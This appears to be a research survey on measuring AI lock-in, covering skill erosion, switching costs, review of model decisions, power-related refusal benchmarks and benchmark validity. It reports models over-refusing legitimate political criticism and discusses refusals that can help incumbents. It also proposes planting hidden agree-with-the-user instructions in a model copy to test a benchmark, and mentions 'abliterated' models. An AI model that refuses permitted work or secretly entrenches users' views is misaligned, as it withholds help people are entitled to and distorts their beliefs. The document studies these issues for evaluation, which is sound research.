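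David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned it, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and a supposedly better layout called Dvorak never caught up. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. Some of it came from tests connected with the layout's inventor, and a later US government test found little reason to retrain typists. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for the effect in a laboratory market and never saw an inferior product stay dominant. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. That probably goes too far, since a short experiment can't reproduce a lost skill or a ten-year contract.

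A benchmark that counted every lasting arrangement as lock-in would count QWERTY, even if the alternative is no better. To show harmful lock-in, a researcher has to show that a better alternative was available and that something blocked it. The effort of switching matters too. In the example, everyone gains 2 points if the whole group moves to B. If retraining takes 1 point from each person, the group should move, but no individual will move alone, so they are stuck. If retraining takes 3 points from each person, the group should stay with A.

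For the housing office, the alternative might be a rival model, a simpler set of written rules or newly trained clerks. Someone would have to test it on the same applications and show that it does better.

### Dependence and gradual disempowerment

In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for ICML 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" to mean excessive reliance on AI. They argue that it makes people lose skills, become less able to function independently and be more exposed when the systems fail. They trace these effects from individuals up to national infrastructure, and warn that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make them much worse. They support their argument with scenarios, not measurements. This kind of dependence makes going back slower and more expensive, but it isn't yet lock-in in the sense used so far, because an office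 can still retrain its clerks.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious argument. People steer governments and markets openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but these systems also serve people because they depend on people's labour and taxes. About 60% of US national income pays for labour. States also rely on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI takes over this work, governments and firms have less reason to care what people want. The paper compares this to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can become less responsive to them.

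Kulveit and colleagues object to an obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and share them out, because it would make citizens dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They think people's loss of influence could eventually become irreversible, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

This is a forecast, and the oil comparison supports only part of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while human influence declines. If this decline also damaged the institutions that fund and build AI, progress might stall.

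Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. These measure how much control people have handed over, but not whether they could take it back. A firm that lets AI make 90% of its purchasing decisions might be able to resume making them within a week, while a firm that delegates only 10% might have nobody left who understands them. Four other indicators come closer to showing whether people could take back control: the institution's performance when the AI is withdrawn, the cost and time of switching, the share of AI decisions that people overturn, and the ability to contest a decision.

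### How well do people work without the AI?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, then lost it without warning. This group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in a control group that never had AI. Part of this gap probably came from excluding anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those who had reached three with the AI's help. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, used a pretest instead, and the gap was smaller, with 71% solved in the AI group and 77% in the control group.

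In that second experiment, most AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial with 52 software developers, where AI lowered comprehension scores except when developers used it for explanations.

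*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a school experiment in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the type of help students received. Nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, with an AI tutor designed to make them think, or without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. The tutor caused no loss in a later exam without AI, but the chatbot group scored 17% worse than the control group, a loss that practice scores alone would not have revealed.

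*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested people immediately after they lost access to an AI assistant and found no harm, and a modest benefit for those with less education. However, the questions were about the task they had just finished. Answering those is easier than doing a new task, so the result doesn't show whether anyone gained a lasting skill.

An organisation can also lose an ability without any employee losing a skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants ChatGPT and training for data science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants did better than a control group, but afterwards showed no sign of being better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. Their own skills were no worse than before, but a firm that dismissed its data scientists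 because the consultants could now do such tasks would have no one to do them if ChatGPT became unavailable.

Asking staff whether they could cope without a system is a poor substitute for a test. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm that stopped using a program to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. Staff had lost skills without it showing, and the change disrupted their work. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that workers and managers may both fail to recognise such a loss while the system is running. Worry about losing skills isn't a good measure either. In a survey of US physicians that Lenharo (2026) cites in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this doesn't show how many had lost any.

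Bans and outages provide unplanned tests of what happens when people lose access to a language model, although the results can be fragile. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, the output of Italian users on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about 50% over the first two business days. But *Beyond Code* (2025) describes another analysis of the same ban that found no significant overall effect, and an improvement among less experienced users. Two days are also too short to distinguish lost skill from the ordinary disruption of losing a tool. A planned test should continue until performance recovers or it is clear that it won't.

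### A withdrawal test with numbers

A Norwegian trial shows how easily such a test can mislead. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used a system that helps to detect polyps, growths in the bowel. This isn't a language model, but the same method would work for one. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the seven less experienced doctors, the published counts give these results:

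| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations pooled | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Each doctor counted equally | 31.8% | 38.6% | 30.1% |

In the pooled figures, detection fell by 3.1 points when the doctors lost the system. That fall shows how much the system had been helping. Testing whether the doctors had lost any skill requires comparing their performance after they lost the system with their performance before they had it, and on that comparison they seem to have improved by 4.5 points.

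The improvement isn't real evidence of learning either. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, so those who already tended to find more polyps contributed most of the data. If each doctor is given equal weight, detection ends 1.7 points below where it started, though a doctor with 14 examinations then counts as much as one with 132. The share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps, also fell from 26% to 15%.

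After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found that the odds of detecting a polyp were 1.03 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). That would change a detection rate of 31.9% to about 32.5% (range 27% to 38.5%). The trial therefore found no loss of skill, but it can't rule out a fall of about five percentage points.

The study also had no control group. Less experienced doctors would probably have improved over two years without the AI, so flat results could mean that the AI kept them from improving. Suppose similar doctors who never used the system rose from 32% to 36% over the same period, while the AI group stayed at 32%. The AI would then have prevented an improvement of four percentage points.

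Other evidence points towards a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Their unaided detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres introduced AI. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so a change in patients or season might explain the fall. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, detection went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

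A test that withdraws a language model would need to measure a wider range of skills, because people use the model for many tasks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns of losses across connected abilities such as reasoning, writing and judgement. The housing office would need to measure how many files its clerks finish in a day and also check whether they can still interview an applicant, apply the rules and explain a refusal.

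### How hard is it to switch?

Suppose the office pays $200,000 a year for its system and an equally good rival would cost $150,000. Switching would take six months and cost $120,000 for new software, training and double-checking. The savings would cover that cost in 2.4 years, so switching is worthwhile over four years. But a manager who has to balance next year's budget will probably reject it.

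AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, may be harder to replace than ordinary software. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla AI, explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt the hidden reasoning their models produce during a task. A customer can send this reasoning back to the same provider but can't read it or pass it on to a rival. A plain-text summary preserves the conclusions, but a rival's model has to reconstruct the rest.

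The article cites a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its hidden reasoning between turns and automatically condense long conversations. This shows that stored reasoning can be valuable, but it doesn't measure how much a customer would lose by leaving, since the rival's model could start building up its own. Mozilla AI also has an interest in the matter because it is developing a tool for switching providers.

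A direct test would give an office's half-finished jobs to a rival AI system and compare the time, cost and errors with those of letting the original system finish. The office should repeat the test with its own staff in place of the rival system, because the results could be very different. An office that can change providers over a weekend is protected from one company's prices, but it might still have nobody who could do the work without AI.

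### Can people overrule the model?

It helps to know how much people defer to a model in ordinary use before asking how often they overturn its decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for those that might give users a distorted picture of reality, or in which users left moral judgements or important personal actions to Claude. In some, people asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

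Severe cases of each problem occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so these problems won't show up as low satisfaction scores.

Sharma and colleagues do not treat all deference as harm. A patient may sensibly follow a doctor's advice, and someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS has lost little that matters. Transcripts also seldom show what people did after the conversation. These were consumer chats, which provide little evidence about an office where a manager decides whether clerks may disagree with the model.

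When people review a model's decisions, the share they overturn is easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose the model decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong, and reviewers correct 20 of those. They have overturned 2% of decisions and caught 40% of the errors. If a better model makes only ten errors and reviewers correct four, the overturn rate falls to 0.4%, although they still catch 40% of the errors. The rate would fall to zero if reviewers stopped reading the files, but also if the model made no errors.

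The office can tell these cases apart by planting some wrong decisions among those the reviewers see and measuring the share they catch, which is a much better indicator than the overturn rate. It can intercept any planted errors the reviewers miss before an applicant is affected. Reviewers should also see decisions known to be correct, since a reviewer who rejected every decision would catch every error.

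Applicants also need a way to challenge decisions. Few appeals might mean that people are content, or that nobody told them they could appeal. A better test would be to submit appeals in cases with a known mistake and record how long each takes, what it costs, whether the office gives a usable reason and whether it corrects the mistake. The person who hears the appeal needs both the authority to reverse the decision and enough knowledge to reach a different one. An appeals officer who asks the same model for a second opinion may lack that knowledge.

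Models can also make it easier or harder for people to resist an institution. *Blind Refusal* (2026) asked 18 models to help users evade rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Where the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, Grok-4 helped in 70% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 54%. But Grok-4 also helped in 34% of the control cases, compared with 3% for Claude, so a high rate of help doesn't by itself show that a model distinguishes bad rules from good ones. Evading a rule is also different from challenging it openly, and a model that refuses to help with evasion might still be very good at drafting appeals.

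The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for material criticising leaders and governments in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech, where open criticism is probably needed most, compared with 14% of requests about more permissive countries.

### Do models help people entrench their own power?

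*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 576 requests for help with shifting power, none of which specified illegal means. Models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. In this last group, refusals rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society. Models were also less likely to help a user who claimed to be an AI agent.

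Models refused power grabs more often than the other two rates combined would predict, so Martorell and colleagues hypothesize that models oppose entrenchment of power. The evidence for this is thin. The requests came from newcomers, established users and dominant users, but the user's level of power had no detectable effect on refusals within any single type of request. When the researchers pooled all the types, models refused more powerful users somewhat more often (p = 0.032).

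A high refusal rate could favour entrenchment. Suppose a mayor who wants to abolish term limits and a challenger who wants to unseat the mayor both ask a model for help. Both want to gain power at someone else's expense, but a model that refused both would help the mayor stay in office. A lock-in benchmark should therefore use matched requests from incumbents and challengers, and check whether the model treats legitimate competition differently from an attempt to end it.

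The wording of a request also matters. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios, such as building a mass surveillance system. The models differed greatly in how often they resisted explicit requests, but all five complied almost every time when asked for a routine change to software whose code openly served an authoritarian purpose. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts 96 of Hall's requests and adds others about lawful, nonviolent political activity. Using both kinds helps distinguish a model that resists authoritarian projects from one that just avoids politics.

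### What belongs to the model, and what to the organisation or the market?

Tests like *PowerBench* compare how models respond to the same requests, so differences in the results mostly come from the models, though a company that hosts a model may add its own filters. Withdrawal and overturn rates are harder to attribute to a particular model. In the school experiment, both AI tools ran on GPT-4, but only one lowered exam scores, because of how it was set up to help. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations on which users gave feedback, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't attribute this to any version of Claude, because the people giving feedback may also have changed.

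An experiment could separate the causes by varying both the model and the working rules. Suppose several housing offices use model A or model B, assigned at random. In half of the offices with each model, reviewers see its answer straight away, and in the other half they have to write down their own decision first. The share of planted errors they catch might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
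|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see the answer first | 40% | 44% |
| Reviewers decide first | 70% | 74% |

Changing the rule shifts the result by 30 points, compared with four for changing the model. If model A were tested under the strict rule and model B under the lax one, A would look far better, even though B does slightly better under either rule.

A checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) labels safeguards against over-reliance as technical or organisational. Designing the interface to discourage automatic approval is technical, while training staff and regularly reassessing how much they rely on AI are organisational. Even the technical safeguards may be part of the product rather than the underlying model, since two companies can build very different interfaces around the same model.

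Contracts, prices and market share are not properties of a model, so testing the model alone can't measure their effects. If the share of cities using a model to allocate housing support rises from 5% to 80%, the model's mistakes affect far more people and cities have fewer experienced clerks to hire, even though its answers are the same. Hall also notes that the head of an AI company who could change a model at will might gain great power from it, and that no test of the public version would show this.

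## How could anyone check that a lock-in measure works?

Nobody can check a measure of lock-in risk the way a weather service checks its forecasts, by comparing hundreds of them with what happened. Lock-in may take decades to set in and may happen only once, and by the time anyone could be sure of it, it would be too late for the knowledge to help. So a benchmark could rank models in the wrong order for years without anyone noticing.

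Psychologists face a milder version of this problem. They can't observe intelligence or depression directly, so they collect indirect evidence of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the thing it is named after. AI researchers have begun to borrow these methods. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

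### Four kinds of validity

A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of what it measures. A lock-in test should therefore cover at least persistence, entrenchment, diversity loss and institutional dependence. Stacity covers none of these directly.

It's harder to say whether these aspects belong in one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, first asks whether a single underlying tendency drives the answers that the score adds up, a question most benchmark papers skip. Lock-in risk probably doesn't come from a single tendency, since a model could flatter each user without making users more alike. A composite score can still be useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not go together. But each part of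 a composite needs its own evidence.

Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing agree. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks of the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly did. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two rankings was often close to zero or negative. A model's rank on bias therefore depends on which bias test someone picks. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

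Agreement can also be misleading. In the same study, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a concept. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks that use an AI judge and those that don't, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. Two lock-in tests that both relied on an AI judge might therefore agree because of the judge. Comparing a test of the model's text with a trial with human volunteers would be more convincing.

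Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) show in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* how much the scoring method can matter. They took five safety benchmarks and scored the answers to each one's prompts with all five scoring methods. For one benchmark's prompts, its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer rated about 12% of them unsafe.

Discriminant validity, conversely, requires that a test not agree closely with tests of other things. The benchmarks in that study did badly on this requirement for political campaigning, the category closest to lock-in. Their campaigning scores reflected the benchmark more than the harm. Different benchmarks' rankings for campaigning had an average correlation of only 0.37, while the campaigning ranking within a single benchmark had an average correlation of 0.76 with that benchmark's rankings for other harms.

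If a lock-in test measures the wrong thing, that thing will most likely be general capability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the separate abilities researchers extract from benchmark results with standard statistical methods are often just proxies for model size. BBQ, a test of social bias, illustrates the problem. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracks scores on reasoning tests more closely than it tracks scores on other bias tests. A lock-in score could fail in the same way, because capable models tend to be persuasive. Researchers would need to show that the score still distinguishes between models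 of equal capability.

Predictive validity, the ability to forecast later results, matters most for lock-in and is the hardest to establish.

### One model, several value profiles

Researchers should check that a score doesn't depend on the question format before they test whether it predicts anything. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 configurations of open-weight models the same 5,144 situations in several formats, including rating possible responses one at a time, choosing between two responses, and writing an answer. The researchers converted each set of results into a profile of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power.

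If a model had one stable set of values, its ratings, choices and free answers should produce nearly the same value profile. Among the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. GLM-4.7 ranked stimulation and benevolence highest in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers, so an average of the three profiles would describe none of them well.

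The lower figures for free answers may partly reflect the scoring. One method detected no values in almost half of the free answers, while four others detected at least one in about 97%. Because of such gaps between methods, none of the configurations met the researchers' own standard for claims about free answers. Choices had a different weakness, since the order of the two options affected them in all 18 configurations with enough data to test.

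This is a strong argument for scoring free answers in a lock-in benchmark despite the difficulty, because they are what users read. Yes-or-no items like Stacity's are closer to the ratings and choices.

*STONIC* also reports a result that a poorly designed lock-in benchmark might count as entrenchment. Models strongly preferred their own earlier answer to a ready-made alternative, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always chose the alternative) to 1 (always chose their own). But they received no new evidence between writing the answer and choosing it, so they had no reason to change their minds.

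### Surrogate endpoints

Doctors often have to judge a treatment before they can observe its final effect. They use surrogate endpoints, which are proxy measures for a slower outcome, as blood pressure is for strokes. Medical researchers have learned from hard experience how these proxies can fail.

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die. Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats well. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned 1,498 patients who had responded to them to either a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs reduced a real warning sign, but they could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

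A marker that predicts an outcome can still be a bad guide to whether a treatment works. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the much stricter condition that the marker must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If a treatment can affect survival by some other route, an improvement in the marker doesn't guarantee that patients will live longer.

Diversity loss can stand in for lock-in only if it reliably comes before lock-in, excluding cases where people agree because they have learned something, and if preventing it also prevents lock-in. The second condition looks doubtful. Suppose a company responded to a bad diversity score by giving each user a chatbot with a different personality and different opinions. Beliefs across the population would become more varied and the score would improve, but each user might be as hard to persuade as before, or harder. A society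 could also become locked in through contracts and lost skills while its citizens still disagreed widely.

One-month retention may also be a poor guide to long-term retention. Model A might retain 40% of its effect after a month but only 5% after ten years, while model B retains 30% and then 20%. The one-month figure is a good surrogate only if such reversals are rare, and nobody has followed people for long enough to know. Retention is also good when a chatbot corrects a false belief, such as the psychology myths in Corbett and Tangen's experiment. A benchmark that penalised it would favour chatbots whose corrections wear off, so the measure would have to cover only beliefs that the evidence doesn't support. Even then, it would indicate lock-in risk only if retention in individuals led to stability across generations.

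Neither marker comes close to meeting Prentice's condition. They may still work as warning signs, as the extra heartbeats did, as long as nobody treats an improvement in a marker as proof of lower risk.

### Planting the fault

Chemists test an instrument by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking whether the instrument detects it. Researchers could test a lock-in benchmark in much the same way:

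1. Take a model and make a twin with hidden instructions to agree with users, give only facts that support their views and cast doubt on sources that oppose them.
2. Make another copy with a harmless change, such as a more formal tone.
3. Run the benchmark on all three versions without telling the scorers which is which.
4. Repeat with weaker versions of the first twin that follow the instructions in only half of conversations, then in a tenth.

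A copy of the model altered to cause entrenchment should score worse than the original, and a copy altered only to sound more formal should score the same. As the entrenching change gets weaker, the gap between the first copy and the original should shrink. This test takes days, and a benchmark that fails it isn't measuring what it should.

The study by Khan and Hadfield-Menell contains a loose analogue. Three of its 13 models were "abliterated", or altered to stop them refusing requests. Two of the three were among the four least safe models in every ranking, but one model trained for finance moved across nine rank positions depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. The weaker twins matter because a benchmark can detect a crude fault and still be useless for comparing ordinary models.

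In a test of this kind on the Martingale Score, He and colleagues told models to argue only for their existing beliefs, and the results were mixed.

A planted instruction also has to affect people. Velez and colleagues' hidden instruction changed what their chatbot said but barely moved its users' opinions. A benchmark that flagged a twin like that would be detecting the instruction, not entrenchment. So at least one trial with volunteers has to confirm that the twin makes people less responsive to evidence.

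Such a trial could be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,570 people in each of two groups, or 3,140 in all. The counter-evidence test has four groups and compares two differences, so it needs about 12,500 people for an effect of that size. A stronger planted fault with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would cut this to about 1,400. Surveying the same people beforehand would also reduce the number needed by removing some of the noise.

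### Does today's score predict next year's opinions?

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose judging AI agents by predictive validity, defined as the correlation between a system's rank in the original tests and its rank in new ones. Researchers could apply the same idea to lock-in over a short period by scoring ten models now, randomly assigning each volunteer to use one of them for a year, and then measuring how far the volunteers' views had hardened.

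The number of models is a serious constraint. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and with six it has to reach 0.89. A moderate but useful correlation of 0.5 would be indistinguishable from chance. Companies also replace their models every few months, so some of the ten might be withdrawn before the year was over.

Comparing scores with ordinary opinion polls would be cheaper, but people choose their own chatbots, so any difference between users might have existed before they chose one. The score should also predict more accurately than simple forecasts, such as one based only on how many hours people spend with the chatbot.

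Researchers can test a lock-in measure on historical data instead of waiting for future outcomes. For example, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns that got Fox News on cable between 1996 and 2000 with towns that didn't, and estimated that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that did. A back-test would use whatever surveys exist from the first year or two after a new medium arrived to calculate persistence and the spread of opinion, then check whether these figures predicted the differences between places twenty years later.

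Back-tests can easily go wrong because people who know how history turned out tend to pick cases that fit. Researchers should therefore fix the formula first and include media that people feared but that had little lasting effect. Old surveys also seldom followed the same people or tested their response to new evidence. And television doesn't converse with viewers and isn't retrained on what they write, so a measure that works for television might not work for chatbots.

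### Can simulated users replace people?

Because human trials are slow and expensive, researchers often use language models to simulate users. These simulations reproduce some features of human answers but are much worse at reproducing changes of opinion.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. 391 people in Britain gave their views on three subjects, such as universal basic income, then read three Reddit comments on each and answered again. Six models each simulated every participant. When given a participant's real starting view, five of the six showed no significant overall lean. Their average error for an individual was still 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones did, but by smaller steps, and the models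 were poor at predicting which comments people would find convincing. Without the real starting views, all six failed. Giving the models details of a participant's age, background and personality made no consistent difference.

Models also have trouble recognising what persuades someone. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models replies from r/ChangeMyView to judge, half of which had changed the original poster's mind. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, when random guessing would get 50% wrong. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced something new, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging several models wouldn't solve the problem.

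Errors like these could distort each part of a lock-in measure. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 341 people who had seen other participants' opinions. Eleven of the 12 models followed the others' views more closely than the real participants had, so a population simulated with them would lose diversity too fast. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports the opposite problem in group discussions. Groups of five AI agents started with about a third of the diversity of human citizens' assemblies. Their views then spread out as they talked, while people's views usually draw closer together. The direction of the error seems to depend on the set-up, so researchers can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

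*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records and put them through similar stages. The table gives the share in favour of resuming, among those who took a side, for the panel and for two of the six models.

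| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna agents | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash agents | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

With all six models, most agents ended up opposing the reactors, although the real panel favoured them. The simulated discussion was much shorter than the panel's three-day session, which may explain part of the gap. But the agents ended with fairly similar opinions even when they couldn't see what the others said, so much of the change didn't come from discussion. In another test, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides when the researchers presented an opposing argument as the agent's own previous statement. A measure of persistence based on such agents would partly reflect what their prompts told them they had said before.

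More lifelike simulations won't necessarily estimate a chatbot's effects more accurately. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled real ones was only weakly related to how well they estimated the treatments' effects. Choosing models and prompts for their realism could even make the estimates worse. Realism is therefore another surrogate endpoint that failed, which matters here because every lock-in measure that involves users estimates an effect.

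Simulated users are useful for finding bugs and rehearsing a trial. Anyone who wants to use them to measure an outcome should first show that they reproduce the *difference* in that outcome between the chatbot and control groups of a completed human trial. No one has done this for entrenchment.

### Scoring the benchmark itself

A measure that works in a careful study can still mislead people once companies and regulators use it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a system for scoring the reliability of benchmarks. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them, grouped under five headings: longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility.

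BenchRisk assigns each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and multiplies the two to get the risk. For example, if developers can run a benchmark without limit, they can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. Restricting these runs cuts the likelihood by 0.7, to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark is credited with the difference of 0.56. BenchRisk adds up these reductions and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

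Of the 26 benchmarks in the study, 24 scored 28 or lower for longevity, mostly because their authors had published the questions. The highest overall score, 74, went to AILuminate, a safety benchmark that one of BenchRisk's authors helped create. The severities and reductions are expert guesses, and scoring also takes judgement. When five reviewers independently scored BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions.

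Stacity isn't among the 26, but it would lose points for at least two reasons. Anyone can download its questions. A language model also wrote many of them, which could favour or penalise particular models. Keeping the questions secret would protect a lock-in benchmark from tuning, but it would also stop outsiders from running the planted-effect test. Designers could publish some of the questions and give independent testers access to the rest.

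BenchRisk measures precautions, so a high score doesn't show that a benchmark predicts anything. BenchRisk also leaves out failures specific to simulated users, and a lock-in benchmark might well depend on such users.

### Is validation impossible?

A sceptic could accept every check described so far and still deny that any of them validates a measure of *lock-in*. The checks cover periods of days to decades, and the sceptic disputes whether their results extend to the centuries that the claim is about. Cardiologists discovered that their marker was misleading by counting deaths in two groups of patients, but there is only one human history, with no control group. A marker that worked for today's chatbots might also stop working once AI systems ran companies or wrote laws. A respectable-looking score could also reassure people who would otherwise have stayed alert. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*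 (2026) reports that even in ordinary fields such as education and health care, researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real outcomes they are supposed to represent.

The best reply is that researchers can check parts of the causal chain separately. Engineers estimate the risk of a rare reactor accident without waiting for many accidents, by testing pumps and valves and combining their failure rates. The chain for accidental lock-in might look like this:

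| Link | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The model favours the user's existing view | Plant the bias and see whether the score detects it |
| Users become less responsive to evidence | Run the counter-evidence test against a control group |
| The change lasts | Test the same people again a year later |
| It spreads across a population | Randomly assign whole groups, such as schools, to different models |
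| Later models learn the hardened views | Train copies of a small model on writing by users and by non-users |
| Institutions make the result hard to reverse | Withdraw the model from some offices for a few months |

Multiplying estimates for all six links would give a very rough figure. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 5.5 (two to the power of √6). If all six errors are in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 64.

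Comparing two models is easier. If the last three links are the same for both, they cancel out, and researchers need only the ratio between the models on each of the first three. With each ratio typically off by a factor of two, the combined ratio is off by a factor of about 3.3. That is accurate enough to identify a model ten times worse than another, but not one 50% worse.

This reply doesn't fully answer the sceptic. The links may strengthen one another, for example if people trust a chatbot more because their government uses it, in which case a simple product understates the risk. The table also leaves out any route to lock-in that nobody has thought of. Even if researchers validated all six links, their evidence would cover only years or perhaps decades. They could reasonably say that one model hardens people's views more than another over a year, but would have no tested way to turn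 that into a probability that those views will last for centuries.

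## How should a benchmark be built so that models can be compared?

Nobody has built a benchmark that compares how much different models harden people's views. The design proposed below combines methods that researchers have so far used separately.

### Three tiers of testing

Companies release models faster than anyone could run trials with volunteers. The proposal therefore tests every model cheaply and only some of them thoroughly:

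1. Every release gets automated tests. These give the model evidence of known strength and check how far its confidence moves, compare its answers when the user does and doesn't state an opinion, and count the distinct ideas in repeated answers. They also send matched requests for power from incumbents and challengers.
2. Models with worrying results go on to conversations with randomly assigned volunteers. These follow the counter-evidence test, with further surveys after a month and a year.
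3. Every year or two, researchers study ordinary use. They record how often chatbots take sides on the benchmark's topics, give a new version to a random half of consenting users, and withdraw the model from some offices for a while.

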